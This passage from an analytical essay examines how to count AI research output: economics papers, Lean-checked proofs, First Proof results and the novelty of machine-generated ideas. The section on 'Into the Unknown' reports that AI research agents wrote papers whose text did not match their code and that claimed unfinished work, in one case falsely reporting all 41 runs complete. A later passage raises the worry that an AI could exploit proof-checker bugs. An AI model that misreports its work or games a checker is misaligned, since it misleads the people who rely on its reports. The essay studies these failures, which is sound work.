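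That is a high standard, because most human papers never get into journals like these. The judges were also language models that had learned what a good idea is from the prestige of the journals that published it. But the difference in methods doesn't depend on the judges' taste. Among the APE papers, 74 percent used difference-in-differences, versus 24 percent of the human papers. This method compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed in places that did not. Li suggests that APE favors it because of how APE searches for policy changes.

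Models and people may also rate the same feature of a paper differently. Li's scoring model gave APE and human papers scores that did not differ significantly for robustness, meaning the extra tests that show whether a result survives other reasonable assumptions. A Chinese economics researcher quoted by 苏 had looked through nearly all of the 200 or so APE papers then public, and found these tests often missing or done only as a formality. The researcher thought very few of the topics were worth pursuing and would have rejected most papers outright. Later APE papers may be better than those 200, or a model may give credit for a section with the right heading.

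Errors reduce the count further. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes figures from *The Economist* on an AI check of 1,000 APE papers. None was free of errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, in some cases enough to overturn the main result. Human papers are hardly ever free of errors either. When a firm called Refine checked 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026, it flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper. The rate of severe errors is a more informative comparison, since one in ten of the human papers had a grave error, against more than eight in ten of the APE papers. At those rates, about 900 of every 1,000 top-journal papers would be free of such errors, compared with 158 of every 1,000 APE papers. This comparison is rough because the two checks used different methods and the journals had already rejected most of the papers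 they received.

APE chooses its own topics, so a poor paper may only reflect a poor choice of topic. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had scientists choose the topics instead. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a good follow-up must contain. The scientists proposed 15 problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, with the original paper, its code and data, and no time limit. The resulting 135 papers took an average of 14 hours each.

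A language model then graded every paper against three conditions: integrity (the paper honestly describes what the agent did), completeness (nothing required is missing) and the scientist's own standard for success. Each condition is a list of specific items. For the main results, a paper had to pass every item, but Lee and colleagues also report how many papers passed at least 90 percent of the items.

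| Condition | Passed every item | Passed at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 21 of 135 | 31 of 135 |
| Completeness | 1 of 135 | 15 of 135 |
| Scientist's bar | 0 of 135 | 12 of 135 |

The other 114 papers had integrity defects. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 some numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not finished. Carelessness seems to explain much of this. One agent planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of its schedule, and wrote a program that checked for completed runs against that schedule. The program therefore reported that all 41 runs were complete.

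The completeness standard is stricter than most journals' because it requires items such as a dated plan written before the experiments. No human took the same test, so nobody knows how many human papers would pass. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none. GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, which is a reason to be suspicious of the grades.

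In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a different company's model regrade 30 of the papers. The second model ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so favouritism probably does not explain the ranking, but it passed twice as many papers. If that held for all 135 papers, 42 would pass and 93 would still fail. They also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the numbers without proper support, about four in five existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. An author can correct that kind of mistake, but not an invented result. The failed papers may therefore contain more real work than the word "integrity" suggests, though a reader would have to find it.

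Some systems make far fewer mistakes of this sort. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports an audit of five research systems that confirmed 22 errors in papers' headline scores. None came from ScientistOne, although its developers carried out the audit. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports a manual check of four machine-written papers, in which only 1 of 559 numerical entries was wrong. Most of the remaining errors were conclusions that went beyond the experiments, which the checkers found in 5 of 150 claims. If machine-written papers continue in this direction, their numbers will be right, but readers will still have to check whether the evidence supports the claims made about them.

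### What a paper costs other people

None of these defects makes a paper quicker to deal with. Furman's *AI-Generated Economics Papers* describes a system that turns a topic, often a single line, into a complete economics paper with no human involvement in between. Furman presents the results as experiments and has not submitted them anywhere. One is 65 pages long, so a referee who spent two minutes on each page would need over two hours to read it, whether it was excellent or worthless. The manuscript is therefore still the right unit for measuring an editor's workload.

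The preprint server arXiv receives roughly 24,000 submissions a month, according to Physics Today. Its moderators decide whether each one belongs on the server, but they do not referee it. If each decision took five minutes, the moderators would spend 2,000 hours a month, the full-time work of 11 or 12 people. A 50 percent rise in submissions would add another 1,000 hours, even if every extra paper were rubbish. Doubtful papers take longer, and CERN Courier reports that the number held back for review has climbed faster than the rejection rate, and that the staff and volunteer moderators are under "major strain".

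During 2026, arXiv restricted who may submit, then what they may submit, then how much. Since 21 January, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reports. In May, according to 404 Media, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence, such as made-up references, that they did not check a language model's output. The Next Web cites an audit that found at least one fake reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and 1 of every 277 in early 2026. Despite this tenfold rise, the rate is still below 0.4 percent, so a rule that depends on such signs will remove only a small share of submissions.

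The third measure is a cap on how many papers one person may submit, which Jones (2026) reported in November in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*. The cap applies regardless of quality, so it limits an author with many good papers as much as a careless one. It is a crude way to improve the literature, but it makes sense if the aim is to share out the moderators' time.

Large public datasets can be split into more papers than any hospital team could write. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), for example, records many facts about the diet and health of thousands of people. A dataset that covers 100 habits and 50 illnesses has 100 × 50 = 5,000 possible pairs, each of which could become a paper. Even if no habit had any link to any illness, about 250 pairs would pass the usual 5 percent test for statistical significance, and an AI system can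 write up all of them. Yam News' *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊* (2026) reports that the publisher Frontiers now requires authors who only analyse public data of this kind to add a new experiment or data from their own institution. This makes papers harder to produce, because a language model cannot supply either by itself.

In one year Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts because they were simple queries of public data, over 3,000 of them from NHANES. If each took half an hour to reject, the total would be 6,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Submission counts are therefore a better measure of the work AI makes for editors and reviewers than counts of published papers, because a journal can be overwhelmed by manuscripts it rejects while its published output stays flat. However, journals seldom release their submission counts.

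## Verified results

A count of verified results includes only claims that have passed a check, so it avoids much of what makes a count of papers a poor measure of knowledge. Anyone who uses the count has to name the check, because different checks catch different errors. A proof assistant checks every logical step of a proof. An expert referee reads the argument and decides whether it holds. In a replication, a second team repeats a study with new data to see whether they get the same result. In laboratory synthesis, chemists make a predicted compound and measure it to confirm they made the right one. Of these checks, only the proof assistant can be expected to give the same result to everyone who runs it.

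### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof assistant checks a proof down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking, and a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it.

The most famous case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), it was 17 million lines of Lean code rather than a traditional research paper. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement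 of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had compared the theorem in the code with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that a number of bugs turned up in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has yet to see one try this unprompted. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

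A Lean author can also declare any statement an axiom, including the one to be proved, and the code will still compile. Sutherland (2026) therefore confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes to check the whole proof on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. A person reading one line a second would need more than two working years to read it.

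The communities ended their statement by looking forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. The proof had added one to machine output, measured in verified results, but had not yet changed human comprehension.

### Whether the statement is the right one

After a proof passes, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, any number *s* at which the zeta function is zero, except 1 and the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. Without the exception for negative even integers, the statement would be false, because the function is zero at −2, −4 and so on. People tend to notice an error like that because nobody can prove the result. It is harder to notice when a definition accidentally describes something that cannot exist, because every claim about it is then trivially true and Lean will accept a proof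 of any of them.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, measured how often translation into Lean goes wrong. Their system turned 143 problems in theoretical computer science into formal statements. Nearly all compiled, but only 57 to 62 percent kept the original meaning. Counting the statements that compiled would therefore have overstated the number of faithful translations by 60 to 75 percent.

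OpenAI's October release has a similar problem on a smaller scale. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), around 45 percent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. A further passage, quoted in a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), says that 290 theorems have code and that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

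Subtracting the 38 leaves about 252 theorems, but Signal Desk counted 300 main results with complete proofs. The two counts may be based on different groupings of the manuscripts. Still, anyone who quotes a count of verified results from this release should say who compared the formal statements with the papers.

The number of verified results can also rise without any new mathematics. Chen and colleagues found that 22 of the release's 121 problems in theoretical computer science lacked a full Lean proof, and their system later supplied three of the missing proofs. The papers without Lean code may be correct, but they carry a higher risk of error. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had any Lean code.

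### What referees found in First Proof

Most mathematics still has no formal proof, so people have to check it by reading it. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not published. Its first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself first thought its proof for the second problem was probably correct and later concluded that it was not.

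*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten problems, giving them 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others, ProofCouncil, the UCLA Moonshot Harness and Princeton's Momus, came from university teams and ran on commercial models. ProofCouncil was missing one solution because of a technical fault, which left 39 to grade. Thirty expert referees did the grading, and at least two read each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or had only errors so easy to fix that nobody would need to check the correction.

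| System | Solutions passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seventeen solutions passed, but they solve only seven different problems, so counting solutions instead of problems would more than double the result. A single attempt cost between $8 and $951, and the total for all four systems was about $1,300 for each problem that at least one of them solved. Momus did badly partly because of a software fault.

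The referees gave most weight to correctness, so a pass did not mean that a journal would have accepted the paper. On the second problem, ProofCouncil followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz almost line by line in places, down to the labels on the diagrams, without citing it. The solution passed because the mathematics was right, but a journal would probably have immediately rejected a human author who did the same.

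Showing that a solution was wrong could take a lot of work. Wrong solutions tended to give the routine steps in great detail and cover the hardest one only briefly, or to cite papers that did not contain the claimed result. On the fourth problem, ChatGPT cited an earlier paper by the problem's author for a theorem that was essentially the one it was supposed to prove, but that paper contains no such theorem. On the fifth, it cited a real result but overstated it slightly, and the referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

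Most of the refereeing took place at a two-day meeting. If all 30 referees worked both days, they spent about one and a half person-days on each solution. ChatGPT averaged 39 minutes per problem on the nine with recorded times, so on that estimate each hour of its running time required about 19 person-hours of refereeing.

The third batch, in October 2026, had new problems and was scored from −1 to 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, and three other systems four, three and none. It warns against pooling these results with the second batch, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one of the systems, Siege, submitted nothing on five problems and scored zero on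 each. A bad proof could score below zero, so the scale penalized systems for wasting a referee's time, whereas a plain count of verified results treats a wrong proof the same as no submission.

### Twenty-two million theorems, or one

Verification removes false results but leaves trivial ones. A program can print 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and so on forever, and the proof checker Lean will accept every line.

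*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports which algebraic laws imply which others. An example of such a law is *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, where ◇ is any rule for combining two things into one. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws and tested whether each implies each of the others, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Between September 2024 and April 2025, volunteers and automated tools answered all of them and checked every answer in Lean.

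About 8.2 million of the implications are true, but only 10,657 needed a direct proof. The rest follow mechanically, for example because A implies C whenever A implies B and B implies C. One law, *x* = *y*, holds only when there is a single thing to combine. It implies all the others because any equation is true when both sides can only be the same thing. The project found that 1,496 laws, counting *x* = *y* itself, are equivalent to it. They account for 1,496 × 4,694, or about 7 million, of the true implications (86 percent).

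Simple counterexamples and automated searches refuted most of the 13.9 million false implications. Perhaps two dozen needed their own delicate constructions, and the hardest took months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. The project produced 22 million verified results if every answer counts, but only about 24 if we count just the hard refutations.

The Riemann hypothesis counts as one result, so by the first of those measures the project's total is 22 million times as large. But the proof could also be divided. Alpöge's main file has five headline theorems, one of which extends the hypothesis to a wider family of functions. One of Sutherland's checkers accepted the 1,468,418 declarations behind these theorems (definitions, lemmas and theorems, some from Lean's existing libraries), and each passed the same check as the headline result. The verified result therefore fails the splitting test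 unless someone decides in advance which statements count.

Counting verified results also fails the copying test, because a proof assistant accepts old theorems as readily as new ones. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues wrote 43.1 million lines of code to check a classification that about a hundred mathematicians had completed over several decades. Although the theorem was not new, the work was useful because the team found a problem in one of the published arguments and proved the step another way. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports that checking another known theorem cost about $25,000 in AI subscriptions and rented servers. That figure excludes the time of mathematicians who clarified what the statements should say.

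Counting formal proofs could also encourage people to produce them carelessly. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that a rushed effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

### Weighting the theorems

An obvious fix is to give each theorem a weight and add up the weights. The usual candidates for the weight are the theorem's difficulty, its later use and the age of the problem.

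Difficulty usually means how long a problem takes people, and First Proof records this for many of its problems. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into theirs, and ChatGPT produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on another, and all four systems failed, including ProofCouncil, whose attempt cost $951. If human time sets the weights, the problem ChatGPT solved for $11 counts for many times more than the one no system solved. The weight also depends on whose time is counted. The first problem in the set took the people who contributed it several days, but a referee thought an expert who knew certain papers could have solved it in a few hours. Weighting by difficulty in effect brings back the human-time equivalent, but only for correct results.

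Weighting a result by the age of the problem assumes that people kept trying and failing to solve it for as long as it was open. Many problems on old lists have been neglected, and some have already been solved. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found solutions in papers that he did not know about. Even if all ten proofs were correct, none was a new result. Weighting by age would have made the mistake worse by giving extra credit for the years in which the database listed a solved problem as open.

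New versions of old problems are also hard to count. First Proof's second problem is a variant of a conjecture that stayed open for almost 50 years before Schwartz proved it. Three systems solved the variant by adapting Schwartz's proof. The mathematics doesn't settle whether their work should count as the solution to a 50-year-old problem or to a new one.

Later use is arguably the best measure of importance, but it takes years to accumulate, so recent theorems all score near zero. Machines can also generate later use themselves. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) reports that tens of sequel papers, many written with heavy help from AI, appeared within a week of an AI system's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. A formal library would allow a more exact count of the later proofs that depend on a theorem, but that count would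 rank basic facts such as *a* + 0 = *a* above the Riemann hypothesis. Weinreich also points out that mathematicians value hard problems partly for the research they provoke. Much of that research comes before the solution, so a count of later use would miss it.

Later use is probably the best of these weights for a historian studying the 1970s but nearly useless for comparing people with machines this year. The mathematician William Thurston went further and objected to counting theorems at all.

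### Counting the failures

A list of successes doesn't show how much each success cost. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased version of its Astra model, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, or an average of $200 per result. In a blog post, Willison (2026) reads the figure as up to $2,000 per problem, although OpenAI's wording fits a total better. Willison also objects that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

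The missing number matters a great deal. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, then

cost per verified result = c / s

where c is the cost of one attempt and s is the share of attempts that succeed. At $200 an attempt, a result costs $200 if every attempt works. At the 9 percent success rate of OpenAI's October release, it costs about $2,200. Because good open problems are in limited supply, success rates may change as systems use up the easier ones.

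*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports its failures. Five models each tried 68 open conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. At the limit, Astra's 66 failures would cost $19,800, or $9,900 for each conjecture it resolved. The actual bill was nearly double because the testers did not yet know the model's prices.

A full record also shows partial success. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, four mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. It improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. One of the four, Terence Tao, told the magazine that AI's successes in mathematics were scattered in "a big sea of unreported failures". Human mathematicians also rarely report the months they spent on proofs that did not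 work, so a comparison that counts failures by machines should include those by people.

### Where checking becomes the bottleneck

In a post written after the release of GPT-5.5, Terence Tao argued that producing, verifying and digesting proofs no longer proceed at roughly compatible speeds. The database of Erdős problems had nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions awaiting assessment, up from one or two at a time. Assessing a solution involves searching the literature as well as checking the proof, since many correct solutions turn out to be rediscoveries, as in the screening of 700 Erdős problems that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite.

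A simple formula shows what a queue does to the number of verified results:

V = q × min(A, R)

Suppose machines make 1,000 claims a year (A), referees can check 200 of them (R), and 44 percent of the checked claims pass (q), the rate in First Proof's second batch. Then 88 results are verified that year (V). If the machines double their output to 2,000 claims, V is still 88, and the backlog grows by 1,800 claims a year instead of 800. Doubling the number of referees raises V to 176. More accurate machines also raise V, because referees then spend less of their time on proofs that fail.

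Referees were scarce even before AI. Weinreich writes that editors often struggled to find a single one, even for great work. Proof assistants can relieve much of this shortage in mathematics, because computers check the proof line by line and people only have to examine the statement and its definitions. Those can be long and difficult, but they are usually much shorter than the proof.

The empirical sciences have no such shortcut. A-Lab, the robotic laboratory at Berkeley, attempted 58 compounds in 17 days. At that rate it would need about 300 years to attempt GNoME's 381,000 stable crystals, and a hundred such laboratories would need three years. Someone would also have to identify the products reliably, which critics say A-Lab failed to do. Some checks take just as long with more equipment. AI can help to choose better experiments and analyse them faster, but a trial that measures survival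 after five years takes at least five years, whether a person or a machine thought of the drug.

An empirical check also gives a weaker guarantee than a proof check. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 effects, none of them real, and scientists test each at the usual 5 percent threshold. About 50 will pass by chance, and two or three of those will pass a replication at the same threshold. A sound proof checker accepts no false theorems, however many a machine submits. Adding verified theorems to replicated findings therefore combines results that meet very different standards of evidence, and the total is a poor measure of either kind.

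A count of verified results is most useful alongside the number of claims made in the same field. Suppose 1,000 claims yield only 88 verified results. If the count is low because referees had no time to read 800 of the claims, a funder would do better to pay for more referees than for a faster model. If referees read all 1,000 and rejected 912, more referees would add nothing, and the money should go towards making the machines more accurate.

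## Novel ideas, and how many of them are different

A research idea is a question and a proposed way to study it. It has no result to verify yet, so people who count ideas usually ask whether they are new. This can mean that an idea is absent from the existing literature (novelty) or that the ideas in a batch differ from one another (distinctness).

The ten Erdős solutions that Kevin Weil announced were rediscoveries, so they were not novel, but they were distinct because each dealt with a different problem. Conversely, if a system generates one new experiment and rewords it 999 times, none of the 1,000 proposals is in the literature, but they all describe the same experiment.

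A count of ideas therefore needs two deductions:

I = N × d × v

The number of distinct new ideas is I = N × d × v, where N is the number of ideas a system generates, d is the share left after removing repeats within the batch, and v is the share of those that nobody has published. If a system generates 1,000 ideas, 30 percent of them are distinct and half of the distinct ones are new, then I = 150. The other 850 are repeats or already published, so the redundancy is 85 percent. Someone who checked the ideas only against the literature might report 500, because they would count the repeats.

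### Ratings, distances and phrases

Experts who know the literature can rate how new an idea looks to them, but a reviewer who reads four proposals cannot tell that the same system also produced fifty near-copies of one of them. Finding the copies requires comparing every idea with every other, and a batch of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 4,000 ideas that is about 8 million pairs, which would take one person 16 years of full-time work at 15 seconds a pair.

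Researchers usually compare ideas by converting each one into a text embedding, which is a list of numbers, and calculating the cosine similarity of each pair. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) treated two product ideas as the same if they scored above 0.8. Two travel sewing kits scored 0.82 and counted as one idea. Two portable seat cushions, one gel and one memory foam, scored 0.74 and counted as two, although Meincke and colleagues called them almost identical. A heated mug and a desk lamp scored 0.36.

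These scores depend on wording as well as content. The same idea written in two languages should score 1 but in practice scores less. Different embedding programs can also give very different scores for the same pair. The program compares only the texts it receives, so a low score within a batch is no evidence of novelty. The gel cushion could score low even if a shop had sold it for years.

A third approach is to count phrases. In *Quantifying the cognitive extent of science* (2015), the information scientist Staša Milojević took samples with equal numbers of articles and counted the different phrases in their titles. Because the samples are the same size, a field does not score higher just by publishing more. But the count rises when an old idea gets a new name, and it misses new ideas described in familiar words.

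New terms also give a rough idea of how often human researchers repeat one another. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* discusses a set of new keywords, 5.6 percent of which first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers may share an author, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3 percent is a plausible rate. That rate probably misses many repeats, because two people can have the same idea and give it different names.

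### An experiment with 49 experts

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a language model's research ideas in natural language processing with those of experts. Each idea had to propose a new way of prompting a model and fit one of seven topics, such as coding or factual accuracy. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one proposal within ten days, for $300.

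The machine ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. The system searched for related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A language model then rewrote every proposal, human or machine, in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell human proposals from machine ones were right half the time.

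Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. For a third group of proposals, one of the experimenters chose the best machine ideas by hand.

| Average score | Human ideas | Machine ideas, ranked by the model | Machine ideas, ranked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
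| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The machine's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the unit of analysis was the review, the idea or the reviewer. The small human lead in feasibility could be chance.

The reviewers didn't agree much with one another. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other half put those ideas on the same side 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Reviewers of full papers at a leading AI conference reached 71.9 percent on the same measure. Proposals are harder to judge than finished papers because they have no results.

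The contest also compared the machine's best ideas with fairly ordinary human ones. Thirty-seven of the 49 experts thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the participants ranked their idea in about the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. The machine's 49 ideas came from the top of a pool of 28,000. This comparison is fair for a laboratory that wants to know what it would get from each source, but it is a poor test of whether the model is more creative than an expert.

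Most of the 28,000 ideas were also duplicates. Si and colleagues compared each idea with all earlier ones on its topic, using a similarity cut-off of 0.8, and found that only about 200 of every 4,000 were not duplicates. New ideas became rarer with each batch until the number of distinct ideas levelled off. The seven topics therefore yielded at most about 1,400 distinct ideas, a twentieth of the raw count. The reviewers could not have noticed the repetition, because they saw only the ideas left after duplicates were removed.

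### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested the ratings in a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and asked each to carry out a randomly chosen idea from either an expert or the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

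Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the machine ideas than for the human ones. The machine ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

Some promising ideas don't work, so the fall in effectiveness is unsurprising. The fall in novelty is harder to explain, since trying an idea doesn't make it less new. Reviewers who read a full paper can see exactly what the method does, which may help them recognise it as a version of something familiar. If so, novelty ratings of short proposals partly measure how new an idea sounds.

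### Estimating how many ideas a method can reach

The 200 distinct ideas on a topic might be nearly everything that Claude could produce with that prompt, or a small part of a much larger supply. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, so they catch some, mark them and put them back. The more often they catch a marked fish, the smaller the population is likely to be. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, used this capture-recapture method to estimate the supply of ideas.

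Suppose a method can reach T different ideas and is equally likely to produce any of them each time. The chance that one particular idea fails to appear in a single draw is 1 − 1/T. The chance that it fails to appear in N draws is (1 − 1/T)^N, which is very close to e^(−N/T) when T is large. All the other ideas have appeared at least once, so the expected number of distinct ideas, U, is

U = T(1 − e^(−N/T))

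Kornish and Ulrich write the same formula with a in place of 1/T. Anyone who knows N and U can solve it for T. In one of their five data sets, 58 students proposed 290 products (N) for the college market, each priced under $50, and human raters found 271 distinct ideas (U) among them. The formula gives T ≈ 2,115, since 2,115 × (1 − e^(−290/2,115)) = 271. The students had found about an eighth of the ideas that a much larger group of similar students would eventually have reached.

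In Si and colleagues' experiment, N = 4,000 and U = 200. If T = 200, then N/T = 20 and e^(−20) is about two billionths, so U is almost exactly 200. The estimate is therefore about 200 reachable ideas per topic, all of which the system had already found. If every idea were equally likely, the system would have found all but one after about 1,060 draws, and almost all of the other 2,940 draws would have been repeats.

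Meincke and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same kind of product task. With a prompt that made the model work in steps, about 11.7 percent of some 1,200 ideas were repeats. That leaves about 1,060 distinct ideas and gives T ≈ 4,700. With a basic prompt, T was about 3,700.

### Why the estimates are rough

Ideas are not equally likely. Suppose 160 common ideas make up 99 percent of a model's draws, and 10,000 rare ones share the other 1 percent. In 4,000 draws, the model would produce all 160 common ideas and about 40 of the rare ones, or 200 in total. The formula would give T = 200, but the true number is 10,160. The low estimate would still be a good guide to how many new ideas further draws would produce, because another 4,000 would add only about 40.

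GPT-4 produces some ideas much more often than others. In a sample of about 1,200 of its ideas, Meincke and colleagues found a collapsible laundry hamper 30 times and a portable smoothie maker 30 times. If 3,700 ideas had all been equally likely, each would have appeared about 0.3 times on average.

Kornish and Ulrich allowed for unequal probabilities by using the frequencies they observed in each set of ideas, which raised their estimates by only 4 to 10 percent. But this correction assumes that ideas nobody has produced yet follow the same frequency pattern as those already seen, so it would miss a large number of very rare ideas like the 10,000 in the example.

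The formula also assumes that each draw is independent of the earlier ones. The students worked separately, so their ideas were close to independent. Si and colleagues put the titles of all earlier ideas into the prompt and told the model to avoid repeating them, and Meincke and colleagues kept earlier ideas in the model's context during their long runs. If a model follows an instruction to avoid repeats, repeats become rarer and the estimate of T is too high. But seeing earlier ideas can also make a model's new ideas more alike. When Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 five good ideas together with their similarity scores, the new ideas were more alike than those from any of the other 34 prompts.

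The similarity cut-off can matter more than any of this. Kornish and Ulrich's raters grouped the students' 290 product ideas at several levels of similarity, and the estimated supply of distinct ideas varied greatly with the level. The totals below use the estimate that allows for unequal probabilities.

| What counts as the same idea | Distinct ideas among the 290 | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
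| Identical, or nearly so | 271 | 2,334 |
| Meets the same specific need | 147 | 225 |
| Belongs to the same general category | 88 | 103 |

The students had found 12 percent of the estimated total number of distinct ideas by the strictest standard and 85 percent by the loosest. Even the strictest standard depends on a chosen threshold, since it treats two ideas as identical if 70 percent of the raters who saw both said they were. If the threshold is half the raters, the 290 ideas include 252 distinct ones, and the formula for equal probabilities gives a total of about 1,000 instead of 2,115.

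The splitting test applies to ideas because anyone can turn one idea into two by changing a detail, and both will count if the standard for treating two ideas as the same is strict enough. Ideas are therefore a usable unit only when that standard is stated with the count.

Two ideas can each resemble a third without resembling each other. In the student data, a chain of near-identical pairs linked a combined backpack and umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve, which is obviously a different product. To avoid this, Kornish and Ulrich merged ideas only if every pair in the group matched. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if it resembled any earlier idea, even one that was itself a duplicate. If idea B has a similarity of 0.8 to both A and C, the similarity between A and C can be as low as 0.28. Some of the 3,800 "duplicates" may therefore be unlike any of the 200 ideas that were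 kept, and the true number of distinct ideas may be higher.

Human raters judged the students' ideas, while a program judged GPT-4's at a cut-off that counts a gel cushion and a memory-foam one as different ideas. The students' supply of about 2,100 products and GPT-4's 3,700 therefore don't show that the model has more ideas. When Meincke and colleagues used the same program on both, the students' ideas were more varied, with an average similarity of 0.243, compared with 0.377 for GPT-4's with the basic prompt. A gap ratio in ideas also needs the same cut-off for P and C.

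### Machine ideas compared with published papers

Newer studies cover many more fields. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave sets of five related papers to five research systems, each running on five language models. They collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. For each area, they measured the breadth of the ideas as the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs. Machine ideas had a breadth of 0.554, which was 7.5 percent lower than the 0.599 for human papers in the same areas.

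The machine ideas were narrower in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics they were broader by 0.008, a difference small enough to be chance. Tang and Yang don't identify a cause. Even in mathematics, the machine ideas stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human work did.

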